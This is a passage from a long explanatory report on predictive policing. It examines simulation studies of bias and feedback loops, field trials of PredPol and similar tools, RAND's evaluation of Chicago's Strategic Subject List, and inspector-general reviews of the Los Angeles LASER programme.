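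The model given all the data assigned each district about the right number of hot spots. The model given only reported crimes assigned Usaquén 20 per cent of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy 126 per cent. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 per cent of victims reported the crime, a square needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be marked as a hot spot.

This simulation includes no police patrols, so all of the error comes from differences in who calls the police. Rich and poor districts both lost hot spots, though Akpinar and colleagues expect a clearer divide between rich and poor districts in cities where reporting tracks income more closely.

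Victim surveys can be used to correct for underreporting. In the simulation, dividing each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. Suppose one square in Usaquén has ten crimes and another has eight. At a reporting rate of 13 per cent, police would hear of about one crime from each, and quite often they would hear of more from the square with eight. Dividing both counts by 0.13 would not correct the order. To fix that, the city would need a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas, and the surveys would have to record where each crime happened, since victim surveys usually record only where the victim lives.

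The survey would also go out of date. According to *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), people's willingness to report depends heavily on whether they see the police as just and legitimate. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee in which residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, called the police far less after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. In a model, that drop in calls would look like a drop in crime.

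### The European simulation

*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes two simulations of an invented city, with some settings taken from police statistics in Berlin, Madrid, Barcelona and Vienna. FRA combined crimes reported by the public with crimes discovered by patrols. It assumed that police record only a third of all crime and that a patrol makes officers five times as likely to detect a crime.

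The first simulation had two neighbourhoods and assigned patrols in proportion to forecast crime. Both neighbourhoods had the same amount of crime, but one started with 80 per cent of the patrols. When the forecast was each neighbourhood's share of past records, the 80–20 split never changed. With naive Bayes, a basic machine learning method, the neighbourhood that started with more patrols had all of them after about 40 weeks. Even when the patrols were evenly split at the start, naive Bayes sent them all to one neighbourhood. In ten runs, each neighbourhood ended up with all the patrols five times, after anywhere from 75 weeks to more than 400.

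FRA blames the tendency of machine learning models to exaggerate small differences in their training data. Mathematical limits on extreme forecasts helped somewhat, but cleaning up the historical data did not seem to help much by itself. The Bogotá problem appeared here too. If two neighbourhoods had nearly equal true crime but one reported more than twice as large a share of its crime as the other, the neighbourhood with less crime could get more of the patrols.

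In the second simulation, the earthquake formula ranked 25 squares, and the top five each got five times as many police as each of the other 20. True crime was the same everywhere, but five squares started with more recorded crime (50 per cent more according to FRA's main text, double according to its technical annex). After a year, forecasts had risen for those five squares and fallen for the rest, and they stayed that way through the second year.

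FRA then removed the initial error by setting the historical records equal to the true rates, which it took from Berlin's car theft statistics. The forecasts for the top squares still rose too high within a year. This result would be worrying for the Los Angeles deployment, which covered car theft, but it depends on assuming that a patrol makes detection five times as likely. That is hard to believe for car theft, because victims usually report it themselves.

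### Does the bias come from the data or the model?

Akpinar and colleagues also ran their test with a much simpler model, a moving average of past crimes in each square. It produced much the same skew, which suggests the skew came from the data. But they point out that the two models work in similar ways, so this does not show that every model would produce it.

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop even when the data are fair. They scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares and ran PredPol's formula for 48 simulated days. Police recorded about 30 per cent of crimes by default and more where the forecast was high. A feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the squares had split into two groups, one with many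 recorded crimes and one with few, although crime was equally likely in every square.

Chapman and colleagues' own control run undercuts the claim about the model. When police recorded no extra crimes, the same formula correctly treated the random crimes as background. The researchers conclude that the reinforcement comes from sending police to the forecast locations. They did not test another formula in the same loop, so their results cannot show that PredPol's is worse.

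The simulated city also had an extremely high crime rate. One run had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per square, whereas real boxes in Los Angeles typically went weeks without a target crime. When the simulation used lower crime numbers modelled on police data from Kent, in England, the loop was weaker and the results were inconclusive. The loop did not form when the default recording rate was higher and patrols raised it less.

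Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, suggest that the limited number of police officers is another cause of hot spots. They say that Chapman and colleagues sent police to the ten highest-ranked regions, so hot spots would have appeared even if the model had rated every region the same. The 2022 paper instead describes a sliding scale, on which extra recording rises from nothing at two standard deviations below the average forecast to its maximum at two above. The objection still applies in a weaker form, because the scale adjusts to how spread out the forecasts are. Even if they differ only by tiny random amounts, some squares get nearly the full boost and others almost none.

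FRA's results are consistent with this. When patrols were proportional to forecasts, the starting split of patrols was the least important factor FRA tested. When the patrol rule favoured five squares, the historical records determined the outcome. FRA changed the formula as well as the patrol rule, so the difference can't be attributed to the patrol rule alone. But a rule that must always pick five squares will do so even when the squares don't differ.

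Akpinar and colleagues' simulation used unequal data and no patrols, while Chapman and colleagues' used equal data and patrols that changed the records. Both results can be right, because unequal reporting or a strong enough feedback loop between patrols and records is enough to skew a forecast. An auditor who checks only the training data or only the formula could miss either problem. Auditors also need to check the rule for assigning patrols.

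### PredPol against hot spot maps in Baltimore

None of this shows that a city would be better off without the software. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that human analysts have often worked from the same records, with unequal results. Many police forces that bought forecasting tools already used hot spot policing, which sends officers to places where crime has recently been concentrated. Semsar and colleagues compared predictive policing with hot spot policing in Baltimore, whose police began using predictive tools around 2018.

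The researchers used kernel density estimation to represent hot spot policing. This method puts a smooth bump on the map at the site of each past crime and adds the bumps together, without giving recent crimes more weight. A one-month map used only the latest month of records. A long-history map and PredPol, which they rebuilt from the 2015 trial paper, both started with a year of records.

The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days, using crimes from the city's real records. Each day the method under test placed the officers. Each officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, so k officers detected it with probability 1 − 0.5^k, which is 75 per cent for two officers and 87.5 per cent for three. Detected crimes were then added to the data the method used to place officers the next day.

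Semsar and colleagues varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assault), and whether the public reported 40 per cent of crimes or none. They ran each of the eight resulting settings 20 times. Each percentage they report is therefore a share of only eight settings, all from one city in one year.

PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, measured by the share of crimes that officers detected over the whole run. It also had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings. It did best in six settings on a second measure of racial fairness, which divides each neighbourhood's share of police by its share of crime. It also spread police most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six settings, with or without adjusting for crime.

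The picture changes when one looks at trends over the 300 days. The paper's summary is that PredPol amplified bias faster than hot spot policing, but its detailed findings depend on the measure:

| Measure of unfairness | Method that changed fastest in most settings | Settings in which it got worse: PredPol | One-month map | Long-history map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in police share | One-month map | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
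| Racial gap in police relative to crime | PredPol | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Inequality between neighbourhoods in police numbers | PredPol | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Inequality between neighbourhoods in police relative to crime | PredPol | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The summary holds for three of the four measures. On the fourth, the racial gap in police share, the one-month hot spot map changed fastest in five of the eight settings. But "fastest" refers to the size of the change in either direction, so a method that was quickly becoming fairer would also count as fast. The last three columns are a better guide to harm. In them, PredPol does worse than the one-month map on every measure, and worse than the long-history map on all but one, where they tie.

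A narrowing racial gap can also be misleading. Whenever a gap narrowed, patrols were moving towards the group that had started with fewer police, so the gap could have closed and then reopened in the other direction if the run had continued. Semsar and colleagues did not extend the runs, because real changes in crime would have become hard to separate from feedback over a longer period.

PredPol's lead in accuracy did not last either. It was the most accurate method in four settings on the first day, but the long-history hot spot map was the most accurate in six on the last day. A city that chose by average accuracy would buy PredPol, while one that considered only the last day would probably keep the long-history map. This fits the urn result that a longer history slows the drift.

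The direction of the bias depended on which crimes PredPol used. Its patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, and towards White ones in most settings when it used all crimes. In the all-crimes simulations, eight of the ten neighbourhoods it most often over-policed (gave a larger share of police than their share of crime) were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. The pattern found in Oakland therefore does not hold everywhere, and a city cannot rely on another city's audit.

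Some of these findings follow partly from how the simulation works. Semsar and colleagues found that the methods treating neighbourhoods more equally also tended to be more accurate, especially with 400 officers. Their detection formula makes this likely, because the second officer in a neighbourhood adds 25 percentage points to the chance of detection, while the fifth officer adds only three. Spreading officers out therefore catches more crime almost automatically, which may explain some of PredPol's lead.

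A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that they treated the police records as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same 40 per cent reporting rate. These assumptions exclude from the simulation the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. If Baltimore's records already understate crime in some places, a method could score well on every measure in the table and still reproduce that undercount.

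The hot spot maps are also stand-ins for what police do without PredPol. In the Los Angeles trials, the analyst's boxes changed far more from day to day than the algorithm's, and a year-long density map would not reproduce that variation. For a city deciding whether to buy or drop a tool, the right comparison is with its own current practice, whether an analyst's map, officers' judgement or simply answering calls. Baltimore's results suggest that replacing PredPol with an automatic map of the same records would leave much of the problem in place.

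### Assumptions about officers and crime

In all the simulations that include patrols, officers go where the forecast sends them. In Los Angeles, most tracked visits to PredPol boxes lasted less than a minute, which would weaken the feedback loop considerably. But Semsar and colleagues note that officers may be more vigilant in an area that software has marked as risky, which would strengthen the loop because they would find more crime there than the number of officers alone would explain. The simulations cannot determine which effect is larger.

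They also leave out deterrence, which can lead a model to move officers away from places where they were preventing crime. Akpinar and colleagues raise this possibility but do not model it. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policy in Bolivia, includes more of these effects. Its patrols reduce risk at hot spots and push some crime into other places. Its residents report more crime when they trust institutions more, so police records can rise while crime stays the same. The results of such a model still depend on the accuracy of its deterrence estimates, which have to come from real patrols.

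A simulation that counts officers per grid square doesn't show whether extra patrols benefit or burden residents, because it doesn't track what the officers do, such as preventing burglaries or stopping teenagers. Lum and Isaac treat extra patrols mainly as a burden, citing links between heavy policing and worse health. Akpinar and colleagues also worry about districts that get too few patrols.

Finally, every researcher had to choose a "true" crime rate. Lum and Isaac used a drug survey, Akpinar and colleagues a victim survey, and Semsar and colleagues the police records themselves. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses a newer method that flags areas whose reporting patterns are unusual compared with those of similar areas. This could help an auditor decide where to look, but it doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from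 the data.

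## Field trials of whether the tools worked

Simulations have to assume how much patrols deter crime, so measuring that effect requires real patrols and something to compare them with. Researchers ran such trials of place-based tools in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia, and RAND studied Chicago's first list of high-risk people. Of the place-based trials, only the one in Los Angeles reported a statistically significant fall in crime over the whole trial, and that result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

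### What the place-based trials compared

In the Los Angeles trial, a daily random draw decided whether officers in three police divisions got the algorithm's map or a crime analyst's. After dropping days when the analyst was away, Mohler and colleagues had 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days. On both kinds of day, the same officers worked the same streets under the same instructions.

Police in Kent, England, ran only the forecasting half of this experiment. For 58 days the algorithm and a local analyst made competing forecasts, but officers never saw them, so the trial measured accuracy and not the effect on patrols. In Maidstone the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8 per cent of crimes and the analyst's 6.8 per cent. In Sevenoaks the figures were 6.8 and 4.0 per cent. The analysts were a fairly weak comparison, since those in Kent and in the Southwest division of Los Angeles did about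 as well as a simple count of the past week's crimes. The algorithm beat that count too, but the trial did not compare it with the kind of year-long map that performed well in the Baltimore simulation.

RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) describes a trial that compared whole police districts. The police department built its own model from past property crime, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season. The model coloured a 400-foot square orange if it had a 40 to 60 per cent chance of at least one property crime in the next month, and red if the chance was higher. Three districts sent overtime patrols to the coloured squares. Three matched districts sent overtime patrols to clusters of recent crime, as they had before. Since both groups used overtime patrols, comparing them should in principle isolate the value of the forecast.

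Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, asked instead what officers should do with a forecast once they have it. They used HunchLab, a program that combined past crime with data such as rents, bus stops and the time of the week. It picked three squares per district for each eight-hour shift. The researchers randomly divided twenty police districts into four groups of five:

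- Officers in the control districts carried on as usual, with no access to the forecasts.
- Officers in the "awareness" districts heard about the squares at roll call.
- The "marked car" districts also had a police car that did little except patrol the squares.
- The "unmarked car" districts did the same with an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes.

The trial covered property crime for three months and then, with the districts reshuffled, violent crime for another three. No group had a dedicated car and an ordinary hot spot map, so if crime fell in the marked car districts, nobody could tell whether the forecast had helped or the car alone was responsible.

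### Did crime fall?

The best-known result from Los Angeles is a 7.4 per cent reduction in crime. Mohler and colleagues obtained it by fitting a line to the daily figures:

crimes per day = μ + β × minutes officers spent in the boxes

Here μ is a division's expected crime on a day without box patrols, and β is the change for each minute of patrol. On algorithm days β was −0.00098, or about one crime fewer per 1,000 minutes. If patrols made no difference, a β at least this far from zero would occur about 2 per cent of the time (p = 0.02). At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week than the roughly 58 expected without box patrols. On analyst days β was −0.00047, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

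The trial randomized which map officers got, but not how many minutes they spent in the boxes. They went there when they had time to spare, and they had less of it on busy days. Mohler and colleagues infer from the lengths of the visits that incoming calls determined how much time officers had. Days with more crime would then have fewer patrol minutes, and β would be negative, even if the patrols deterred nobody.

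It is also unclear whether the algorithm's map did better than the analyst's. The two slopes differ by 0.00051, with a standard error of about 0.00067, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Two of PredPol's founders concede this in a later paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), although in its introduction they still credit the algorithm with doubling the amount of crime prevented.

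The trial's published counts allow a simpler comparison, which relies only on the random draw:

| Division | Crimes per algorithm day | Crimes per analyst day |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Overall, crime was about 1 per cent lower on algorithm days, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. That is consistent with both the advantage of about four points estimated in the regressions and no advantage.

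It is also unclear where the prevented crimes would have happened. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes had only eight fewer crimes on the 117 days when officers had its map than on the 117 days when they did not. A reduction of 4.3 crimes a week would come to about 70 over 117 days, so nearly all of the claimed effect would have to occur outside the boxes. This is possible, and Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees a patrol car may lie low for hours. But that would be a large effect for a few patrols, and the link between busy days and short patrols is a simpler explanation.

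CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime programmes, wrongly describes the 7.4 per cent as a reduction compared with the analyst's patrols, but the paper's figure is a comparison with no box patrols.

In Shreveport, RAND found no statistical evidence that property crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. The trial's six districts were too few to detect anything but a large effect, and the programme did not fully follow its plan. The monthly meetings meant for commanders to agree on tactics never took place, and monthly patrol hours fell by more than 60 per cent over the trial.

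Results looked better in two districts under the same command, where property crime fell by 35 per cent relative to their control districts during the first four months, a statistically significant drop. Officers there worked in pairs, did not answer routine calls, and asked the people they stopped about local burglaries and thefts. The third district used single officers who also answered calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy, and crime there did not change significantly. Its officers worked 1,172 hours, against an average of 2,031 in the other two districts. All three had the same kind of map, so the tactics or the extra hours may have mattered more than the forecast. But this result covers only four months under one command and was picked out after the fact, and RAND declined to say what caused the drop.

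In Philadelphia, districts that used marked cars had 31 per cent fewer property crimes than expected in and around the forecast squares, but the plausible range ran from 73 per cent fewer to 78 per cent more. Roll-call briefings and unmarked cars showed no benefit. Violent crime was 56 per cent higher in the districts that used roll-call briefings and 24 per cent higher in those that used marked cars. Ratcliffe and colleagues found neither increase statistically significant and warn against drawing strong conclusions from them. CrimeSolutions concludes that the experiment probably did not have its intended effects.

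These percentages are based on very small counts. The five control districts had 68 property crimes in and around their squares in 90 days, so a 31 per cent reduction would mean about 21 fewer crimes. At that rate, a true reduction of 10 per cent would take more than five years to detect reliably, even if the districts were otherwise identical. Vendors sell predictions for small squares because officers can patrol them, but so few crimes happen in each square that it is very hard to show that patrolling them works.

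### Who ran the trials

| | Los Angeles | Shreveport | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised by | Day | District | District |
| Compared with | Analyst's boxes | Patrols of recent crime clusters | Usual policing without forecasts |
| Result | Less crime with more patrol time, no clear gain over the analyst | No evidence of a larger fall | Fewer property crimes with marked cars, not significant |
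| Tool built by | PredPol's founders and colleagues | The police department | Azavea, a software company |
| Evaluated by | The developers and police staff | RAND | Academics and police staff with no stake in the vendor |

The Los Angeles paper discloses that five of its seven authors, including PredPol's two founders, held stock in the company. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, which grades policing studies, rates the Los Angeles trial "Very Rigorous" and "Effective" in its *Micro Places* entry. It rates the Shreveport trial "Rigorous", with no evidence of an effect.

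Only one of the three trials found a significant result, and its authors had a financial stake in the product. With so few trials, that could be a coincidence. Randomisation also limited the authors' influence, because it determined which days got the algorithm's map. They were still free to choose how to analyse the data, and the positive finding depends on that choice. An outside statistician with the daily figures could check whether the finding holds after adjusting for how busy officers were.

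### Arrests on algorithm days

Brantingham and colleagues used the same Los Angeles trial to test whether the algorithm changed whom police arrested. The Black, Latino and white shares of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly.

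Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of crimes in the algorithm's boxes. In North Hollywood and Southwest, arrests per recorded crime were about the same as in the analyst's boxes, and in Foothill they were lower (8.5 per 100 crimes, against 14.9). The doubling may still matter to residents, since the algorithm chose largely the same blocks for weeks.

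The study is reasonable evidence against the fear that an algorithm's map would immediately shift arrests towards minorities, but it cannot test for long-run feedback. Officers switched between the maps at random from day to day, and everything they recorded went into the same database. If an incident discovered on an algorithm day raised a block's score, the analyst could see that incident too. Any drift in the records would therefore affect both kinds of day and cancel out in the comparison. A proper test would keep some divisions on one method and some on the other for years. These trials each lasted less than eight months and targeted burglary and vehicle crime, where feedback is weakest.

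The comparison also doesn't show that the arrests were fair to begin with. Suppose one group committed 40 per cent of the offences in a division but made up 60 per cent of arrests on both analyst days and algorithm days. The test would find no difference, even though the group was over-policed on both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they counted only arrests, which made up 1.6 per cent of the department's roughly 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public. The test would therefore have missed an increase in stops and searches.

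### Chicago's list of 426 people

The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to predict who would be killed. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that the model used only two inputs: the number of people someone had been arrested with who later became homicide victims, and the number of victims they were linked to through a shared associate. Recent links counted for more, and each additional link raised the risk by more than the last. The formula put some people's risk at thousands of times that of the general public. The developers did not trust these estimates, so they capped the score at "500+".

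Police staff then edited the list using their own intelligence as well as the scores, so the 426 people whose names they sent to district commanders on 26 March 2013 were not just the 426 highest scorers. The department had declined to choose names at random, but RAND could use the many high-scoring people left off the edited list for comparison.

The comparison pool contained 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim. Most had much lower scores than the people on the list, so Saunders and colleagues estimated each person's probability p of being listed, given their age, record, links and score, and weighted each unlisted person by p/(1 − p). Someone with an even chance of being listed counted as one person, and someone with a 1 per cent chance as about a hundredth. After weighting, the pool carried about as much information as 273 equally weighted people. The groups then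 looked similar on most measures, but the listed people still had higher average scores (269 against 209), which the researchers adjusted for in a further regression.

Over the next year, listed people were not detectably less likely to be shot or killed than similar unlisted people. For shootings, the estimated odds were 20 per cent lower, but the margin of error ran from 63 per cent lower to 75 per cent higher. Three listed people were killed, too few for the study to have detected even a halving of the risk of being killed. The study found no sign that the list saved lives, but it could have missed a moderate benefit, so the BBC's headline, *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*, is a little too strong.

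Homicides in the city as a whole were already falling when the list came in, and the list did not noticeably speed this up. A first analysis found a statistically significant fall of 3.9 homicides a month when the list was introduced, from a long-run average of 38. Saunders and colleagues then repeated the analysis with false starting dates, and every month from October 2012 to March 2013 gave an even larger fall, up to 6.3 a month. Commanders did not yet have the list in those months, so it cannot have caused those falls.

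### More arrests for shootings

The one significant difference between the groups was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this figure rests on very few cases. Police arrested nine of the 426 listed people for a shooting (2.1 per cent), compared with five in the matched group, which had an effective size of 273 (1.8 per cent). Most of the gap therefore appears only after the regression adjustments. Given the standard error, the true ratio could be anywhere between 1.2 and 6.7. Saunders and colleagues tested five outcomes, and the chance that at least one would look this strong by luck is around 7 per cent.

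If the effect is real, the most likely explanation is that police looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, as they said they did. Listed people had more recorded contact with police, but the extra contact explained almost none of the difference in arrests, which fits what police said. Saunders and colleagues think it less likely that the list provoked more shootings, but they could not rule that out. They had dates for only five of the nine shootings, and one of those happened before the list existed.

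Using the list this way may have helped to solve crimes, but it also made suspects of people the model had flagged as potential victims. If evaluators count arrests for shootings as involvement in gun violence, an arrest made because of the list can look like a successful prediction.

### What commanders did with the names

The department expected commanders to act on the list but gave them almost no guidance on how. RAND's researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where senior officers hold commanders to account. Nobody mentioned the list in 68.8 per cent of the presentations, and in another 12.5 per cent somebody acknowledged it without discussing it. In the rest, senior officers gave some advice, such as finding ways to detain listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences, but the researchers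 saw no sign that anyone followed up.

In seven districts, commanders sent officers to contact people on the list, usually at home. In ten, officers were to approach them if they happened to notice them, and the other five did some of both. Only one district had a formal programme, in which a commander and someone from a charity visited people to warn them of the danger they were in. For most people on the list, the intervention was a little more attention from police who already knew them well. Saunders and colleagues questioned whether this counted as a prevention strategy.

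So the study cannot show whether a good programme for these 426 people would have worked. A forecast of who might be shot does not include guidance on what officers should say when they visit. The first list also did not separate violent people from those who were only in danger, and the two groups presumably need different help.

### Better forecasts of rare events

Saunders and colleagues give an example of how a much better forecast can still be of little use. Suppose an old method correctly identifies one future killer per 100,000 people, and a new one identifies six. That is a 500 per cent improvement, but they calculate that the new method would still miss nearly 99.5 per cent of killers. Police would have to offer a prevention programme to 100,000 people to reach those six, and the programme might not stop any of them.

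The 99.5 per cent figure implies about 1,200 killers, three times the number of homicides in Chicago that year, and the paper does not explain where the figure comes from. The same point holds for Chicago's real figures. Of the 405 people killed in the year after the list came out, three were on it, so it missed 99.3 per cent of victims. Listed people were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, but 423 of the 426 survived the year. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 233-fold risk. Even a perfect programme that protected everyone on the list would have prevented only three of the 405 deaths, plus any killings committed by listed people.

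Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what police do to the people on the list. If they offer job training or counselling, including someone who was never in danger mostly costs money. If they watch people, stop them and treat them as suspects, hundreds of people bear that burden so that police can reach the few who are in danger.

### The police reply

The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) argued that RAND's findings were "no longer relevant" because RAND had studied version 1 of the tool. The department was by then using version 5, which it called more than three times as accurate. Version 5 relied less on a person's associates and more on their own recent history, such as how often they had been shot or arrested for violence. The department also pointed out that RAND had not evaluated the prediction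 model itself.

Both factual points are right, and Saunders and colleagues make the second one themselves. The study is not evidence that version 5 forecast badly. But the department did not define "accurate" or publish the evaluations behind its claim. If it meant the share of homicide victims who were on the list, tripling that share would raise it from three of 405 victims to nine, or about 2 per cent. The model's developers reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people on a later version of the list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is far better than the first list, but it doesn't show that listing anyone prevented a shooting.

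The reply also described the study as a test of "Custom Notifications", visits in which police and community members warn people and offer them social services. Only one of the 22 districts made these visits during the pilot. The department said they had spread to every district by 2016, which would be a real improvement on having no plan. It accepted that the programme's benefits "could not be demonstrated" in its first months, and said it was working with RAND to evaluate later efforts. The city's inspector general subsequently reviewed later versions of the model.

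RAND's study appeared more than three years after commanders received the first list, and by then the department had replaced the model several times. Any department that updates its software this often can dismiss a careful evaluation as out of date. To avoid that, it would have to set aside a randomly chosen comparison group for each new version, which Chicago had been unwilling to do for the first version.

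## What city inspectors found in Los Angeles and Chicago

Inspectors general can find out what officers do with a tool on ordinary days, because they have a right to the records and can question the people who keep them. A field trial covers only a few months of policing, under conditions arranged in advance. The Los Angeles inspectors published their review in March 2019 and the Chicago inspectors in January 2020. Neither office tested whether the forecasts were accurate, and most of what they found would not have come out of such a test.

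### The Los Angeles points system

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General works for a board of five civilians appointed by the mayor. The board sets policy for the police department, which the chief runs from day to day. The board ordered a review of three programmes: Operation LASER, which took up most of the inspectors' time; PredPol; and a public opinion survey that the department turned out not to have under contract.

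LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, began in the Newton area in September 2011 with federal money and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas by the time of the review. Police staff and the research firm Justice & Security Strategies designed it and compared it to laser surgery, with violent repeat offenders as the tumours. One part sent patrols to zones with a lot of gun crime. The other, the Chronic Offender Program, used points-based lists of people.

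Analysts scored people on five criteria, and the department changed two of the scoring rules in 2017. Suppose police records describe a man as a gang member. He is on probation, and in the past two years police have arrested him three times for violent crimes and once for carrying a handgun. Officers have also questioned him four times in encounters that count as "quality police contacts".

| Criterion | His record | 2011 rules | 2017 rules |
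|---|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | Recorded as a member | 5 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | On probation | 5 | 5 |
| Violent crime | Three arrests | 5 | 15 |
| Guns | One arrest | 5 | 5 |
| Quality police contacts | Four | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 24 | 34 |

The old rules gave five points for having any violent crime on record, however old, and nothing extra for a second or third. The new rules gave five points for each arrest but ignored arrests more than two years old. A man with four violent arrests a decade ago and none since would have dropped from five points to zero on that part of the score.

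The total also depended on definitions the department never wrote down. When the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General asked for everything on how the programme worked, it received two documents and some slides. These materials gave little guidance on which arrests counted as violent, whether carrying a gun counted as using one, or how to decide that somebody was in a gang. A stricter analyst who rejected the gang label and the handgun arrest would have given the same man 24 points under the 2017 rules instead of 34. The documents did not define a quality police contact either, although contacts could outweigh everything else. Several people had between 20 and 45 points from contacts alone, and 45 contacts earned as many points as nine arrests for violent crime.

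Requiring at least twelve names per area fills the list even if nobody on it stands out. A patrol rule that always picks five squares has the same flaw. The inspectors recommended dropping the minimum, and the department already planned to do so in a revised programme, which would also stop counting gang membership and police contacts.

### How people got onto the list

The inspectors visited eight areas, two in each of the department's four bureaus, and found that each had adapted the programme to its own needs. Two areas ignored the points. Five chose people because officers had suggested them informally, and three of those five calculated the points afterwards so they could enter those people in the database. Three areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Testing whether the points predicted violence might not have shown that, in much of the city, they did not decide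 who went on the list.

When the department suspended the programme in August 2018, its database contained 637 people. Of these, 112 had zero points, apparently because their areas had relied on referrals. Five areas that had not yet started using LASER had people in the database, and three of those areas had produced bulletins.

Only 255 of the 637 records broke the score down by category. Among those people, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for a violent crime (34 had none and 78 had one), and about half had no arrest involving a gun. Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* applied these figures to everyone on the list, but nobody knows how the other 382 people compared. The inspectors also had to infer the number of arrests by dividing the points by five. Under the 2017 rules, that leaves out older arrests, so some people may have had longer violent records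 than the figures suggest. Even so, these are surprisingly few arrests for a list of the city's most persistent violent offenders.

The inspectors then looked closely at 101 people, generally the two highest and three lowest scorers in each area. Some were already in custody, some had been arrested only for non-violent crimes, and some appeared to have too many or too few points. Because the inspectors picked people with extreme scores, these findings do not give an error rate for the whole list.

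The department supplied no bulletin for 42 of the 101 people. There was no rule on keeping bulletins, so some had probably been lost, but others may never have existed. Two of the eight areas the inspectors visited made no bulletins, and Newton, where LASER began, handed over four and said officers had never received them. The inspectors therefore could not tell what, if anything, officers had been told about those 42 people.

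In 2011 the city attorney approved a warning for the bulletins, stating that the person named was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. Sixteen areas submitted the bulletins that survived, but only nine used the approved format. One area's bulletins told officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". The programme's guidance said that stops should be constitutional and legal "in many situations". The inspectors asked the department to change that to all situations.

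The database did not record race, so the inspectors looked it up for the 233 people then marked as active. They were 53 per cent Latino, 31 per cent Black and 15 per cent white. People arrested for violent crime between 2012 and 2018 were 49 per cent Latino, 34 per cent Black and 12 per cent white. The similarity suggests that analysts did not add a large racial skew of their own when they chose among people police had arrested. The comparison cannot show whether the arrests themselves were skewed, and arrests were one of the main inputs to the score.

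### What happened to people on the list

The inspectors read and classified all 2,250 updates that officers and analysts had entered in the database. About a third described arrests, and 14 per cent described stops of drivers or pedestrians. Another 20 per cent described attempts to find people or check that they were complying with their probation or parole. In about 70 per cent of those cases, officers reported that they could not find the person. Seventy-nine entries used the same wording to report a failed attempt. Almost 30 per cent of the people on the list had no updates.

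The inspectors concluded that the programme's direct effect on most people seemed limited. They found one complaint that appeared to arise from a person's place on the list, and one less serious use of force connected with the programme. But for about half of the updates, they could not tell whether LASER was involved. If an officer read a bulletin at roll call and stopped the man a week later, the record would normally show only a stop. The programme's effect may therefore have been larger than the records showed. Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told MuckRock that the review had ignored the people the programme harmed. The inspectors relied on police records and interviews with police staff, which were poorly suited to finding those people.

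The areas also differed in what they did with the names. Four sent letters telling people that police had noticed their repeated arrests and listing services that could help. Two did nothing further, and another told patrol officers to try to contact people every day. The programme had begun as a way to remove offenders from a neighbourhood but had drifted towards deterring them. An arrest would count as a success under the first aim and a failure under the second, so nobody could have evaluated the programme properly without first deciding which aim it had.

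The inspectors praised the analysts for their care in tracking crime and accepted that areas often had compelling reasons for departing from the plan. Some areas had stopped circulating bulletins because residents objected, which made the programme less consistent but probably also less intrusive.

### Hours in the patrol zones and forecast boxes

The department measured its place-based work in "dosage", the time police cars spent in a target area. Satellite tracking recorded 138,498 hours in the 40 LASER zones during 2018, just over half of them from empty parked cars. The department argued that a parked police car can deter crime, which is plausible on a shopping street. But in the three areas with the most such hours, a zone surrounded a police building, so the system counted cars in the station's car park. Those cars contributed up to about a third of the year's total.

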